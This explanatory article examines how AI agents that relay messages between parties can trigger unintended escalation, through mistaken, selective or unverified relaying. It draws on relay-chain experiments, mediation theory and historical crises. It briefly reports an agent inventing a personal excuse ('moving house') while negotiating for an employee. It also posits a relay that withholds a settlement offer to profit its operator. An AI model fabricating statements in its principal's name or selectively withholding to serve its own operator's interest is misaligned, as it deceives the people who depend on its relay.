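# Unintended escalation in multi-agent AI systems that relay messages between parties

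## How a relayed message can start a conflict

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal by observing its surroundings and acting on them with little supervision. In a multi-agent system, several agents send each other instructions, results, offers and complaints, often for people who never read the exact wording. Unintended escalation occurs when the parties behind the agents take increasingly harsh action against each other although none of them intended to. One possible cause is that a message changed as it was relayed.

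The origin is the party whose message is being relayed, and the recipient is the party that acts on what arrives. The relay is an agent or person that receives the message and passes on either the original or a version of it. Each transfer from one agent to the next is a hop, so a complaint that goes from a buyer to an intermediary and then to a supplier makes two hops. Ambassadors, secretaries and mutual friends in a quarrel have long acted as relays. An e-mail server also relays messages, but it copies the text exactly, while a language model normally reads the incoming text and writes a new one. The origin and the recipient seldom get to compare the two texts.

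### Where AI agents carry messages

Inside a single organisation, the relay is often an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts, assigns them to subagents and combines their results. A subagent usually works from the orchestrator's account of what the user wanted, and the user reads the orchestrator's account of what the subagents found. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes how an ordinary company might come to depend on such hand-offs. Its customer service could use separate agents for first contact, technical faults and difficult complaints, which would have to share context whenever a case moved between them. The paper lists misinterpretation and loss of information between agents among the main expected failures.

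Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this hand-off in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation. One model described pictures of road scenes in words, and two other models chose how to drive based on those descriptions. No orchestrator planned the work, but like any subagent, the driving models relied entirely on another model's description of the situation.

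People and companies can also send agents to negotiate for them with other parties' agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a week-long trial in December 2025 in which 69 of the AI company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. Each agent got its instructions from an interview with the employee that lasted less than ten minutes, and consulted nobody after that. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run that counted, and the participants were broadly satisfied.

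During a long exchange in the trial about a day out with an employee's dog, one agent excused its late reply by claiming it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human online. This was funny among colleagues, but in a dispute, an invented fact about the principal's circumstances is a false statement in the principal's name. Principals may also fail to notice when an agent serves them badly. In two runs, half the participants had a weaker model, which got them worse prices, but they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these runs and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. A principal who sees only the result may be a poor judge of what the agent did to get it.

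A mediator carries messages for both sides. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* describes a platform on which a bot named Adri interviews each party in private, asking what happened and what a resolution would look like. Adri then searches the answers for common ground and makes the first, non-binding proposal. Some designs also rewrite what the parties say. According to Product Hunt's *Mediator* (2026), the vendor's listing for a couples app, both partners write to the same bot, neither sees the other's messages, and each receives the other's point in the bot's wording. The listing had one follower, so it is evidence that someone has built such an app but gives little indication that people use it.

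OurFamilyWizard, a messaging service for separated parents, has an AI tool that suggests calmer wording for a draft, but the parent who wrote the draft decides what to send. The sender has therefore read every word the recipient will read, which the couples app prevents by design. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) shows why the wording matters. Its AI agents play both the mediator and the parties, and a mediation succeeds only if all parties accept, so a garbled message that leads one party to refuse is enough to make it fail.

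### One message and three bad deliveries

In mistaken relaying, the message passed on differs from the original, though no one intended it to. In selective relaying, the relay deliberately passes on only part of the original message. Unverified relaying is passing on or accepting a message without checking who sent it, whether the sender had the authority, or whether it is true.

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A company that buys machine parts thinks that one of its supplier's invoices is wrong, and the buyer's agent writes:

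> "We may have to pause orders on Friday unless invoice 114 is corrected; a credit note would do."

This message is mild because it raises only a possibility, with one condition, and suggests an easy remedy. A credit note lets a seller reduce what a buyer owes without reissuing the invoice. A relay agent carries the message to the supplier, whose staff act on whatever the agent delivers.

Suppose the relay tidies up the sentence and drops the hedge: "Orders will pause on Friday unless invoice 114 is corrected; a credit note would do." This version keeps the condition and the remedy but turns a possibility into a plan with a date. The supplier's accounts department needs a week to approve a credit note. Expecting to miss the deadline, the supplier gives the buyer's production slot to another customer on Wednesday, as many careful managers would. The buyer now has no parts coming, even though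 it had not decided to pause orders.

The relay might instead pass on the buyer's warning word for word but leave out the buyer's offer to accept a credit note. The supplier reads only, "We may have to pause orders on Friday unless invoice 114 is corrected." It compares the invoice with the contract and finds that the prices agree. To its staff, the buyer seems to be using future orders as leverage to make them admit an error they did not make. They refuse and ask for payment in full by the due date. A credit note might have ended the dispute without a ruling on who was right, but the supplier does not know the buyer would take one.

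In the worst case, the buyer's original message arrives intact, but with an added sentence that the buyer never sent: "We are withholding payment on all open invoices." The sentence may have been included by mistake from another customer's correspondence, or somebody may have forged it. The relay attributes it to the buyer, and the supplier does not check. Believing that the buyer has stopped paying, the supplier has good reason to limit its losses, so it suspends the buyer's credit, demands payment in advance and recalls a lorry that is already on the road.

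In each of these versions, the supplier acts reasonably and in good faith. But the buyer knows only that it sent a polite note and then lost its slot, got a flat refusal or had its credit frozen. Unless it sees the text that the relay delivered, it cannot easily tell whether the relay garbled the message or the supplier is hostile.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and three co-authors wrote RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) for the United States Air Force. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The monograph is about armed force, but it notes that trade disputes also escalate and that much of its analysis applies beyond war.

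The word "considers" matters in that definition because thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, so one side can cross a threshold without knowing it. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles to attack an air-defence target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation. Similarly, a supplier can give away a production slot as a routine scheduling change, when the buyer may see that as the one thing a reliable partner never does.

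Escalation is deliberate when an actor knows that a step could cross such a threshold and takes it anyway, either to gain an advantage or to signal that worse may follow. It is inadvertent when the actor intends the act but does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. RAND's main historical case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, in which a misunderstood message played a part. As United Nations forces drove north, Beijing tried to convey that it would intervene, but it was too subtle and did not realise that Washington had not understood.

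Accidental escalation results from an error, or from an act that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The following night, British bombers raided Berlin for the first time, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

A supplier that freezes credit because of a forged message does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. It acts deliberately and knows the buyer will mind, but the provocation never happened. RAND considers a close parallel, a deliberate response to a false report of an enemy attack, and concludes that it resembles accidental escalation in some ways. The Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964 shows how far such a response can go. Two days after a real attack on one American destroyer, two destroyers spent hours defending themselves against attacks that historians now recognise never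 took place. The United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities, and Congress authorised the use of force within days.

The other deliveries are closer to inadvertent escalation. The supplier that reassigns a slot thinks it is managing its schedule, and the one that insists on payment thinks it is answering an unreasonable demand. If the buyer then cancels its contract in anger, that step is deliberate. A single quarrel can therefore involve several kinds of escalation, as RAND observes of wars, and each needs a different remedy. Deterrence, the threat of consequences that outweigh the gain, can work against deliberate escalation. It does little against an actor that does not realise it has a choice to make, and that actor needs an explanation. Accidents call for better procedures and more reliable systems. A buyer who responds to the lost slot with a sterner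 warning is using a remedy meant for deliberate escalation, and the warning will pass through the same relay.

According to *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, incidents can escalate a crisis, but truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few conflicts have broken out without authorisation from policymakers. This suggests that one dropped word is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. A relay error can still contribute to a conflict, however, by corrupting the information behind an authorised decision. The manager who freezes the buyer's credit has full authority to do so and considers the decision carefully, but relies on a message that was relayed incorrectly.

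### From miscoordination to conflict

Hammond and colleagues classify failures between agents by the agents' objectives. In miscoordination, agents share an objective but fail to achieve it together. To test this, the researchers gave two driving models the task of making way for emergency vehicles, having trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The clashing conventions caused the failures, which did not require any message to go astray.

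Conflict, in their usage, is a failure among agents whose objectives differ without being wholly opposed. It covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, which means that some other outcome would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The term is broader than in everyday speech and takes in an overfished lake as well as a lawsuit or a war. (Their remaining category, collusion, is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want, such as price-fixing.)

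Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination occurs where interests overlap substantially, although on a strict reading it requires shared objectives, meaning identical preferences over outcomes. The buyer's and supplier's interests overlap substantially when the buyer's agent writes its note. Both firms want the invoice settled and the parts moving, though each would like the other to pay more of the bill. Where preferences are identical, communication is enough to coordinate: one agent announces what it will do and the others follow, because nobody gains by lying or deviating. This reasoning depends on the announcement arriving as its author wrote it.

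When it does not, the supplier protects itself at the buyer's expense against a threat that never existed. The buyer now has a real grievance and a sound reason to protect itself in turn, perhaps by holding back payment until deliveries resume, which would make the forged sentence about withheld payments accurate. Finding the relay's error on Thursday would clear up the misunderstanding, but it would not bring back the production slot or pay for the lorry's wasted trip. The two firms' interests really do diverge over who bears that loss. The outcome is also off the Pareto frontier, since both firms would have preferred a credit note and uninterrupted deliveries, which the buyer had been willing to accept from the start.

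How easily a relayed message starts a conflict depends on the relationship between the sender and the receiver. A subagent that misreads its orchestrator mostly wastes work, and the organisation that controls both agents can correct the mistake. However, Reid and colleagues find that even agents under common management can pursue conflicting objectives. Two companies, or two people in a dispute, may have no common superior to compare what one side sent with what the other received, and each side has its own means of harming the other before the error is corrected.

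## What language models change when they pass on a message

A relay can change a message even when it works as designed. A language model told to brief the next agent, for example, rewrites the incoming text instead of copying it, so it has to choose what to include and how to phrase it. The next agent works only from the new version. If that version drops the words "may have to" from the buyer's note about invoice 114, the next agent cannot detect the omission.

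Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write each relay of a message as s(t+1) ~ T(s(t) | C), where s(t) is the text after t hops, C is the instruction and T is the model. The tilde means that the new text is drawn at random from the texts the model might produce, so the same message can come out differently on another run. The original, s(0), appears in the formula only at the first hop, so after that a model can restore a missing detail only by guessing.

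### A hundred hops

Ghafouri and Ferrara built chains of 100 hops with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to see where this process leads. Each hop was a separate call to the model, with no memory of earlier hops and the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." They ran each chain 100 times. After the last hop, the model rewrote the result once more for a human reader.

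One of the starting texts was an invented 195-word news article about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million on its libraries. It quotes the library director and a councilman who voted against the plan, and it cites a survey of residents. The researchers tracked 26 details, of which an average of 8.8 (34%) remained after 100 hops. By then the text had shrunk to about 50 words, and the final rewriting for a human restored none of the lost details. The name of the city survived in every chain, the city council in half of them and the 6-3 vote in 30%. Percentages, quotations, hedges and the speakers' claims disappeared much sooner. A single hop reduced the survival rate of hedges and claims to about half.

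Ghafouri and Ferrara warn of certainty inflation, in which agents keep a claim but drop the words that qualified it. For example, the councilman said that the budget was "likely to increase", and a later agent might report the increase as a fact. However, the article provides little evidence of this, because it contained only two tracked hedges and three tracked claims. The claims also disappeared as quickly as the hedges.

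A better test used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight. They had the same factual content but ranged from very tentative to absurdly confident, with initial scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 hops, all ten scored close to 4.4. The tentative texts had gained up to 1.78 points and the assertive ones had lost up to 2.60, so relaying lowered assertiveness as well as inflating it. The gap between the most and least assertive texts shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60.

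The model also dropped information about who held each view. A balanced text on data privacy set out three perspectives and presented each as something that people believe. By the end of the chain, an average of 0.91 of the three remained. The model replaced phrases such as "some observers suggest" with talk of frameworks, pillars and principles, and the share of texts that admitted any trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. It showed little sign of taking sides, but it turned a disagreement among people into a list of considerations. Suppose that, in a dispute, the buyer's finance department suspects overcharging while its production manager wants to keep the supplier. If the relay reports only "concerns about pricing and continuity", the supplier won't learn that the production manager is the one person worth calling.

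Models also preserved less of an argument when the message contained others. An environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its key content when it was the only argument, but only 14% when it appeared with three others, two of which people tend to find more persuasive. The buyer's offer to accept a credit note could similarly get lost behind a complaint and a deadline, although the experiment tested policy arguments, not offers.

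About 200 people took part in each of the matching reader experiments, and each person read either the original text or the version that had gone through 100 hops and the final rewriting. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Only 1% of those who read the relayed version could identify the councilman who had objected. They also rated the article's information as less sufficient, at 2.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.49 for the original.

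Readers saw no such warning sign in the sweetener texts. They found both the tentative text (4.42 against 3.78) and the assertive text (4.31 against 3.42) more credible after relaying, and thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate degree of confidence. A recipient has little reason to question a message that sounds measured and well informed. However, few real messages pass through 100 agents, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its likely size.

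### Why most of the loss comes early

The simplest model of a relay chain assumes that every hop keeps the same share, p, of the details it receives, so the share left after h hops is p^h. No single value of p fits these chains at both 20 and 100 hops. The chains kept 34% of the 26 details after 100 hops, which would require a p of about 0.989. That value predicts that 81% of the details, or 21 of the 26, would remain after 20 hops, but the chains had lost two-thirds of them by then. Fitting p to the twentieth hop instead gives about 0.947, which predicts that roughly a tenth of one detail would remain after 100 hops, when the chains still held almost nine.

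The simple model fails partly because some details are much more likely to survive than others. If each type of detail i makes up a share w_i of the message and has its own survival rate p_i, the total left after h hops is the sum of w_i × p_i^h. With a survival rate of one half, only about 3% of hedges remain after five hops, while a city name with a survival rate of one is never lost. The total therefore drops steeply as the fragile details are lost, then levels off when only the durable ones are left.

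A few rewritings also turn the text into a short summary in the model's own style, which leaves little for the next call to cut. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest something like this when they note that increasingly structured text makes similarly structured output more likely. Their averages fit either explanation, and both may be correct.

For a dispute between two firms, the early drop matters more than the plateau. A complaint relayed by one mediator and one assistant has already passed through the hops where hedges and quotations are lost fastest, and a tenth relay would do comparatively little further damage. It is less clear how fast the tone shifts, because the researchers scored assertiveness only at every tenth hop and so could not measure how much of the move towards 4.4 happens in the first rewriting.

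### A relay that lost almost nothing

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, reports a very different result. The messages were work briefs on subjects such as a software migration or a delivery, each built from twelve facts about responsibilities, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. A capable commercial model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, relayed each brief for six hops. A grader that saw only the final message answered twelve questions about the brief and got at least 97.3% right, whether the model had written free prose or filled in a rigid template. Having the model also do a short analysis of the brief at each hop changed the score by less than two percentage points.

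A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse. It runs on a single consumer graphics card and preserved between 61% and 82% of the facts after six hops, depending on the format. For three of the five formats, more names and numbers survived as strings of text than as correct answers, which suggests that some messages kept the right names and figures but matched them incorrectly. In a dispute over money, a message that gives the right sums but names the wrong debtor could do more harm than one that leaves information out.

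Zeng also used a program to replace the name of one responsible person with a false one after the third hop of the small model's chains. Three hops later, the false name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The true name survived about as often in parallel chains without the error, in 86% to 100%. The other eleven facts showed no detectable damage. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the false name, so no relay could have corrected it without going back to the source. If the result carries over to other content, a forged sentence about withheld payments would be as likely to survive as the rest of the buyer's note.

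One chain lost two-thirds of its details, while another lost almost none. The length of the chain explains little of this difference, because the library article lost so many details in its early hops. Model capability clearly matters, as Zeng's small model shows, but both main experiments used capable commercial models. The instructions differed more. Relays asked for "the important parts" could leave details out, whereas Zeng's relays were told to re-issue the complete handoff.

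The content also differed. Zeng's briefs contained facts that are either right or wrong, and the scoring did not cover tone, doubt or whose opinion a statement expressed. A relay could have changed every "should" to "must" and still scored well on most questions. Neither experiment gave both instructions to the same model with the same text, so the results cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the content.

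Older experiments support the view that much of the change comes from the instruction. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 hops with models including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Whatever the starting text, properties such as toxicity tended to drift towards a common value. This tendency was stronger for open-ended tasks, such as taking inspiration from a text, than for rephrasing a text without changing its meaning. In another team's delegation experiment, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng similarly attributes such collapses to stages that have to transform their input instead of preserving it.

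Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models of seven and eight billion parameters translate texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The texts changed relatively little when translated between English and French, and most when translated through Thai. In one story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell on a passing car. By the tenth round of translation through Thai, the fine had gone to a bus. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation, so the offender had become the victim. Making the output less random and the prompts stricter reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

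Models can also lengthen a message or change its meaning. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) passed stories along a chain of 15 agents told to paraphrase them, and the stories grew longer. Human judges found that the meaning had changed in 45.5% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 9.5% with GPT-4.

A company that monitored its relays with software that compares the meaning of two texts could easily miss the problem, because a complaint and a threat about the same invoice are very similar texts. In the same experiment, such software flagged none of the GPT-4 messages, using a similarity score of 0.74 as its cut-off. The library article still scored about 0.78 on a measure of this kind after losing two-thirds of its tracked details. The two teams may not have used the same software, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

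### Growing alarm and muted anger

Psychologists have also studied how messages change as people pass them on. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier had participants pass information about a danger from one person to the next. According to Gaissmaier, in *How Does Risk Perception Change over the Course of Communication Chains?*, the first person in each chain received a balanced overview of a chemical and its risks. The content gradually disappeared, much as it does between models, but the sense of danger grew.

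People seem to do this because they select which information to pass on. According to research summarized in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, they tend to pass on what fits their first impression of a risk and neglect what goes against it. A worried person passes on only the worrying part of a balanced message, so the next person never sees the rest.

Gemini's chains mostly toned messages down instead. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested five versions of a social media post about a new job, ranging from flat to ecstatic. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the most excited version fell from 6.75 to 3.65 over 100 hops, and the next most excited from 5.05 to 1.50. The second of these began cheerful but ended slightly negative, perhaps because words such as "terrified" had lost the happy context around them. Rewriting for a human reader then restored some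 of the warmth. Even so, a relay meant only to tone a message down can make a friendly sender sound anxious.

In a further test, the posts expressed distinct emotions. After 100 hops, a model acting as judge still classified 94% of the posts that began angry as angry and 96% of those that began anxious as anxious. The judge had to pick one of five emotions, so a post with only a trace of anger could count as angry. Only 4% of the posts that began with disgust, the most moral of the five emotions, kept it, and most ended up sounding hopeful.

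Anger and anxiety changed most in the last step, when the model rewrote the text for a human reader. The share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%, and the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. This single rewrite changed these emotions more than 100 rewrites for other agents did. A mediator such as the couples app's bot performs the same step every time it writes to a partner.

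Moussaïd and his co-authors measured how dangerous people thought something was, while most of the 2026 results on emotion concern the wording of a text, so comparing them doesn't establish that people spread alarm and models spread calm. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked readers about a danger, the result resembled the one from human chains. Their text was a debate over whether a university should host a controversial speaker. People who read the relayed version gave more weight to physical safety than readers of the original did (4.43 against 4.00 on a five-point scale), and no more weight to free speech.

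According to Perez and colleagues, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield reported in 2023 that chains of earlier language models favoured threatening and negative information, much as people do. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the model and the task, and a calmly worded message can still leave its reader more worried about the danger it describes.

### Hardened complaints and softened warnings

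A complaint that becomes firmer when relayed is the more obvious danger, and it is how the buyer lost its production slot. The most tentative sweetener texts moved only to the middle of the scale, which suggests that the change is usually moderate and that a relay of this kind is unlikely to turn a query into an ultimatum. But even a moderate change can do harm, because the supplier acts on the difference between "may" and "will".

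Now suppose the buyer writes, "We will cancel the contract on Friday unless you correct invoice 114. This is our final notice." A relay that softens strong language might deliver, "The buyer would like to resolve invoice 114 this week and is reviewing the contract." The supplier treats this as low priority. On Friday the buyer cancels, believing it gave clear warning, while the supplier believes the buyer cancelled abruptly over a routine query. Each now has a reason to call the other's conduct outrageous. China's warnings before it entered the Korean War failed in much the same way, although China had chosen the subtle wording itself.

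These two errors make each other worse. The more assertive half of the texts scored 3.06 points higher than the more tentative half at the start of the sweetener chains, but only 0.25 points higher at the end. If the same happens to complaints, a grumble and a final notice will arrive in nearly the same tone, and the supplier can no longer use tone to judge how serious the sender is. It can treat every such message as a threat and overreact to grumbles, or treat none as a threat and miss the final notice. After missing a final notice, it will probably read the next grumble as a threat.

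Senders can make the problem worse by adapting to it. A buyer that learns the relay softens its warnings has good reason to write harsher ones. If the buyer then switches to a relay that preserves every word, the supplier receives the exaggerated warnings in full.

Much of this is inference, since none of these experiments involved a complaint or threat between parties with something to lose. The reader experiments also give some reason for caution, because a change in wording that shifts what people believe about a message does not always shift what they do. People trusted the relayed sweetener texts more but were no more willing to use sweeteners. Support for the library project and for the university speaker hardly changed either, although readers of the relayed debate felt less confident in their opinion. But these readers had nothing at stake, and a manager who expects to lose a customer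 on Friday has much more reason to act.

### The Gulf of Tonkin reports

The American response in the Gulf of Tonkin shows what can happen when people make high-stakes decisions after seeing only a processed account. The supposed second attack, on the night of 4 August 1964, remained a mystery for decades, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). Part of the evidence for it came from signals intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted North Vietnamese messages and turned them into reports for officials in Washington, who were in no position to review the raw intercepts.

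Robert Hanyok, a historian at the NSA, reexamined this material in a classified 2001 article, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. Like other historians, he found that there had been no second attack. He also concluded that the way the agency presented its intelligence kept decision makers from having "the complete and objective narrative" (quoted in the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery*, 2005). The agency released nearly 200 documents on the affair in 2005 and 2006.

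This may not have been an innocent relay error. Two people familiar with Hanyok's work said he had found that NSA officers deliberately distorted the intelligence to cover up their own mistakes, according to History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok*. Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case that no second attack took place but tried to refute some of his other statements, and Hanyok replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). If the account of a cover-up is right, the officers first made a mistake and then chose what Washington would hear. The officials who ordered the air strikes could not easily tell whether they were dealing with an error or a deliberate distortion.

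## What a relay chooses to pass on or withhold

A relay is selective when it, or whoever wrote its instructions, decides which parts of a message to leave out. NSA officers did this if they chose what Washington would hear about the Gulf of Tonkin. A relay can be selective without lying or trying to cover anything up, because anyone who shortens a message has to choose what to omit. These choices differ from the unintentional loss of detail as a message passes through many relays. Some of the resulting omissions start conflicts, while others prevent them.

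### True in every word

In one version of the invoice dispute, the relay delivered the buyer's warning word for word but left out the buyer's offer to accept a credit note. A fact-checker comparing the delivered message with the original would find no factual error in it.

Three relays could deliver the same shortened note for different reasons. The first is instructed to cut each message down to its main point. The second has room for the whole note but selects what it judges relevant to an accounts department, so it keeps the invoice number and the deadline and treats the remedy as a detail for later. The third belongs to a trading platform that earns a commission on new contracts, so the platform profits if the buyer falls out with its supplier and has to find another. That relay drops the offered remedy because it might end the dispute. The supplier cannot tell from the text which kind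 of relay it is dealing with.

The note misleads because the supplier also draws conclusions from what is missing. Suppose half of all buyers with such a complaint would take a credit note and offer to do so. A supplier that trusts its relay to pass on every offer will assume that a buyer whose complaint arrives without one didn't make one. If the relay drops half of the offers, then of every 100 complaints, 50 are sent with an offer but only 25 arrive with one. Of the 75 that arrive without an offer, a third (25) had one when the buyer sent them. A supplier that knew this would phone the buyer before refusing. The damage depends on the difference between what the relay leaves out and what the recipient believes it leaves out.

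### Facts that never reach the decision

Agents can also withhold decisive facts from partners they are trying to help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment with what psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse of two options, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other option was better.

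Groups running on Claude Mythos 5, one of its developer's most capable models, gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on each of the other models did so in between 17% and 36% of 400 episodes, which is worse than tossing a coin. Single agents that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the decisions were easy once the evidence was in one place.

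Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose members talk mostly about what everyone already knows. People who hold a fact no one else has either never mention it or fail to press it once the others seem to agree. The accuracy figures do not show which of these happened among the agents. The pattern also appears in models other than Anthropic's. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) reports that, across 15 models tested on a benchmark called HiddenBench, groups with divided information were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it.

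Chu and Shen designed their own experiments to find out whether evidence is lost through the format of a message, left out by the sender, or received but not used by the recipient. They generated every test case from known probabilities, so they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer, which is the best prediction possible from a given set of evidence. They could then compare the agents' performance with the best performance their messages allowed.

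Their simplest example of lost evidence involves two agents, one of which knows what type of connector a customer ordered while the other knows what type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent honestly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. The two reports together reveal nothing, but naming the two connectors settles the question. Chu and Shen define this reporting loss as

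ΔP = R*(P*) − R*(U),

where R*(U) is the lowest average prediction error that anyone could achieve with all the evidence, and R*(P*) is the lowest that anyone could achieve from the agents' probability reports, assuming that those reports are exact. In the connector example, all of the useful information is lost even though both agents are honest and correct. In a harder version, in which the product also had to meet requirements for capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Forwarding the specifications themselves gave it in all 60.

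A mediator makes a mistake if it tells each firm how confident the other is but withholds the figures behind that confidence. Suppose a supplier and a buyer are arguing over missing parts on invoice 114. The supplier knows how many parts left its warehouse, and the buyer knows how many arrived. Telling them only that both are "fairly sure of their figures" keeps the quarrel going. Sharing the two numbers would show whether any parts went missing.

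The tests of unsent evidence come close to pure selective relaying, because the agents chose which facts to send and a program copied those facts unaltered. In one task, one agent held a table of service decisions and another knew which row mattered. Messages were limited to 64 tokens, the word fragments that models process. When the first agent chose rows without knowing the question, two versions of the Qwen3.5 model sent an average of 2.8 and 4.9 rows. Seven would have fit, but the agents had guidance to send at most five. The row that mattered arrived in only 10 and 19 of 100 cases, respectively. When the other agent first said which row it needed, both models answered all 100 correctly. A relay is in a similar position to the first agent when it decides what is relevant without knowing what the recipient has to decide.

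The length guidance did more harm in a task where agents took turns speaking. The first speaker had three relevant facts and could send them all within its limit, but its guidance suggested sending no more than two. The two models made 10 and 7 errors in 60 cases. In every error, the messages left out a necessary fact, and the same model got the case right when it received all the facts.

Recipients sometimes failed to use the information they had received. The larger model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, although it answered all 25 when it had more room to reason. The smaller model made 18 errors in exchanges where one agent spoke before the other. In all 18, the question had never reached the agent that made the final prediction, yet in 17 that agent was completely certain of its wrong answer.

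These were small models exchanging artificial facts in pursuit of a common goal, so the error rates are a poor guide to real disputes. But the results do show that a relay can withhold the fact that matters without any motive, just because it has a word limit and misjudges what the recipient needs.

### Withholding that prevents a fight

Some mediators do good by deliberately withholding information. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, model two parties who contest a prize that fighting would shrink. Each party is either strong or weak and knows only its own type. A mediator questions them separately, as in shuttle diplomacy, and then either proposes a division, which they are free to reject, or gives up.

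Suppose the buyer and the supplier are now fighting over $100,000, and a lawsuit would cost them $20,000 of it. If their evidence is equally good, each would expect to get $40,000 in court. If one has strong evidence and the other has weak evidence, the stronger firm would expect $60,000 and the weaker one $20,000. Each firm has a 40% chance of having strong evidence, regardless of whether the other does.

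A mediator with no information might propose an even split every time. A strong firm turns down the $50,000 because it can expect 0.6 × $60,000 + 0.4 × $40,000 = $52,000 from suing. The 64% of disputes that involve at least one strong firm therefore all end in court.

The mediator can do better by asking each firm how strong it is, but a weak firm is tempted to lie in the hope of a bigger share. To discourage this, the mediator sometimes gives up when both firms claim to be strong, and the case goes to court, where a weak firm that lied could face a strong opponent. The table compares a mediator that tells both firms what it has learned with one that keeps it confidential. In each column, the mediator gives up just often enough to make lying unprofitable.

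| Firms in the dispute | Share of disputes | Mediator reveals each firm's strength | Mediator keeps it confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 36% | Even split | Even split |
| One strong, one weak | 48% | $60,000 to the strong firm | $60,000 to the strong firm in 3 of 4 cases, otherwise an even split |
| Both strong | 16% | Even split in 1 of 6 cases, otherwise gives up | Even split in 3 of 8 cases, otherwise gives up |
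| Disputes that end in court | | 13.3% | 10% |

Confidentiality reduces the share of lawsuits by a quarter because weak firms lose less by being honest. A weak firm that admits its weakness to the open mediator always gets the smaller share against a strong opponent, but with the confidential mediator it sometimes gets half. An honest weak firm can therefore expect $47,000 instead of $46,000, so the mediator doesn't have to give up as often to keep firms honest.

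A strong firm accepts an even split from the confidential mediator because it cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The chance that it receives this offer and faces a weak opponent is 0.6 × 1/4 = 15%, and the chance that it receives the offer and faces a strong one is 0.4 × 3/8 = 15%. Since the two are equally likely, the firm expects $50,000 from a lawsuit, the same as the split, and has no reason to refuse. If the mediator revealed that the opponent was weak, the firm would sue.

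The example assumes that both firms care only about their average payoff, know all the odds and the mediator's rule, and settle when indifferent. It also assumes that nothing leaks. Under these conditions, the confidential mediator does as well as an arbitrator that could impose a settlement, which is the main result of Hörner and colleagues.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the mediator will give up. Once it has heard from two strong firms, it knows that both would accept an even split, yet it must send five out of eight such pairs to court. A mediator that wanted peace would be tempted to propose the split anyway, and if weak firms expected that, they would all claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to giving up. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had already criticised earlier models of this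 kind for treating the mediator as an automaton. A relay program could be one, since a few lines of code can draw lots and close a session. But the firms would still need a reason to believe that the operator had installed that code and would not override it.

### When a recipient believes a warning

A relay can also prevent a fight by passing on a true warning, if the recipient believes it. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. The warning was accurate but made no difference. Galtieri asked why he was being told this and answered, "The British won't fight."

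Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the failure to the mediator's motives. Haig sympathized with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain was prepared to fight. Galtieri therefore had reason to expect the same warning in either case, so the warning gave him no information about whether Britain would fight.

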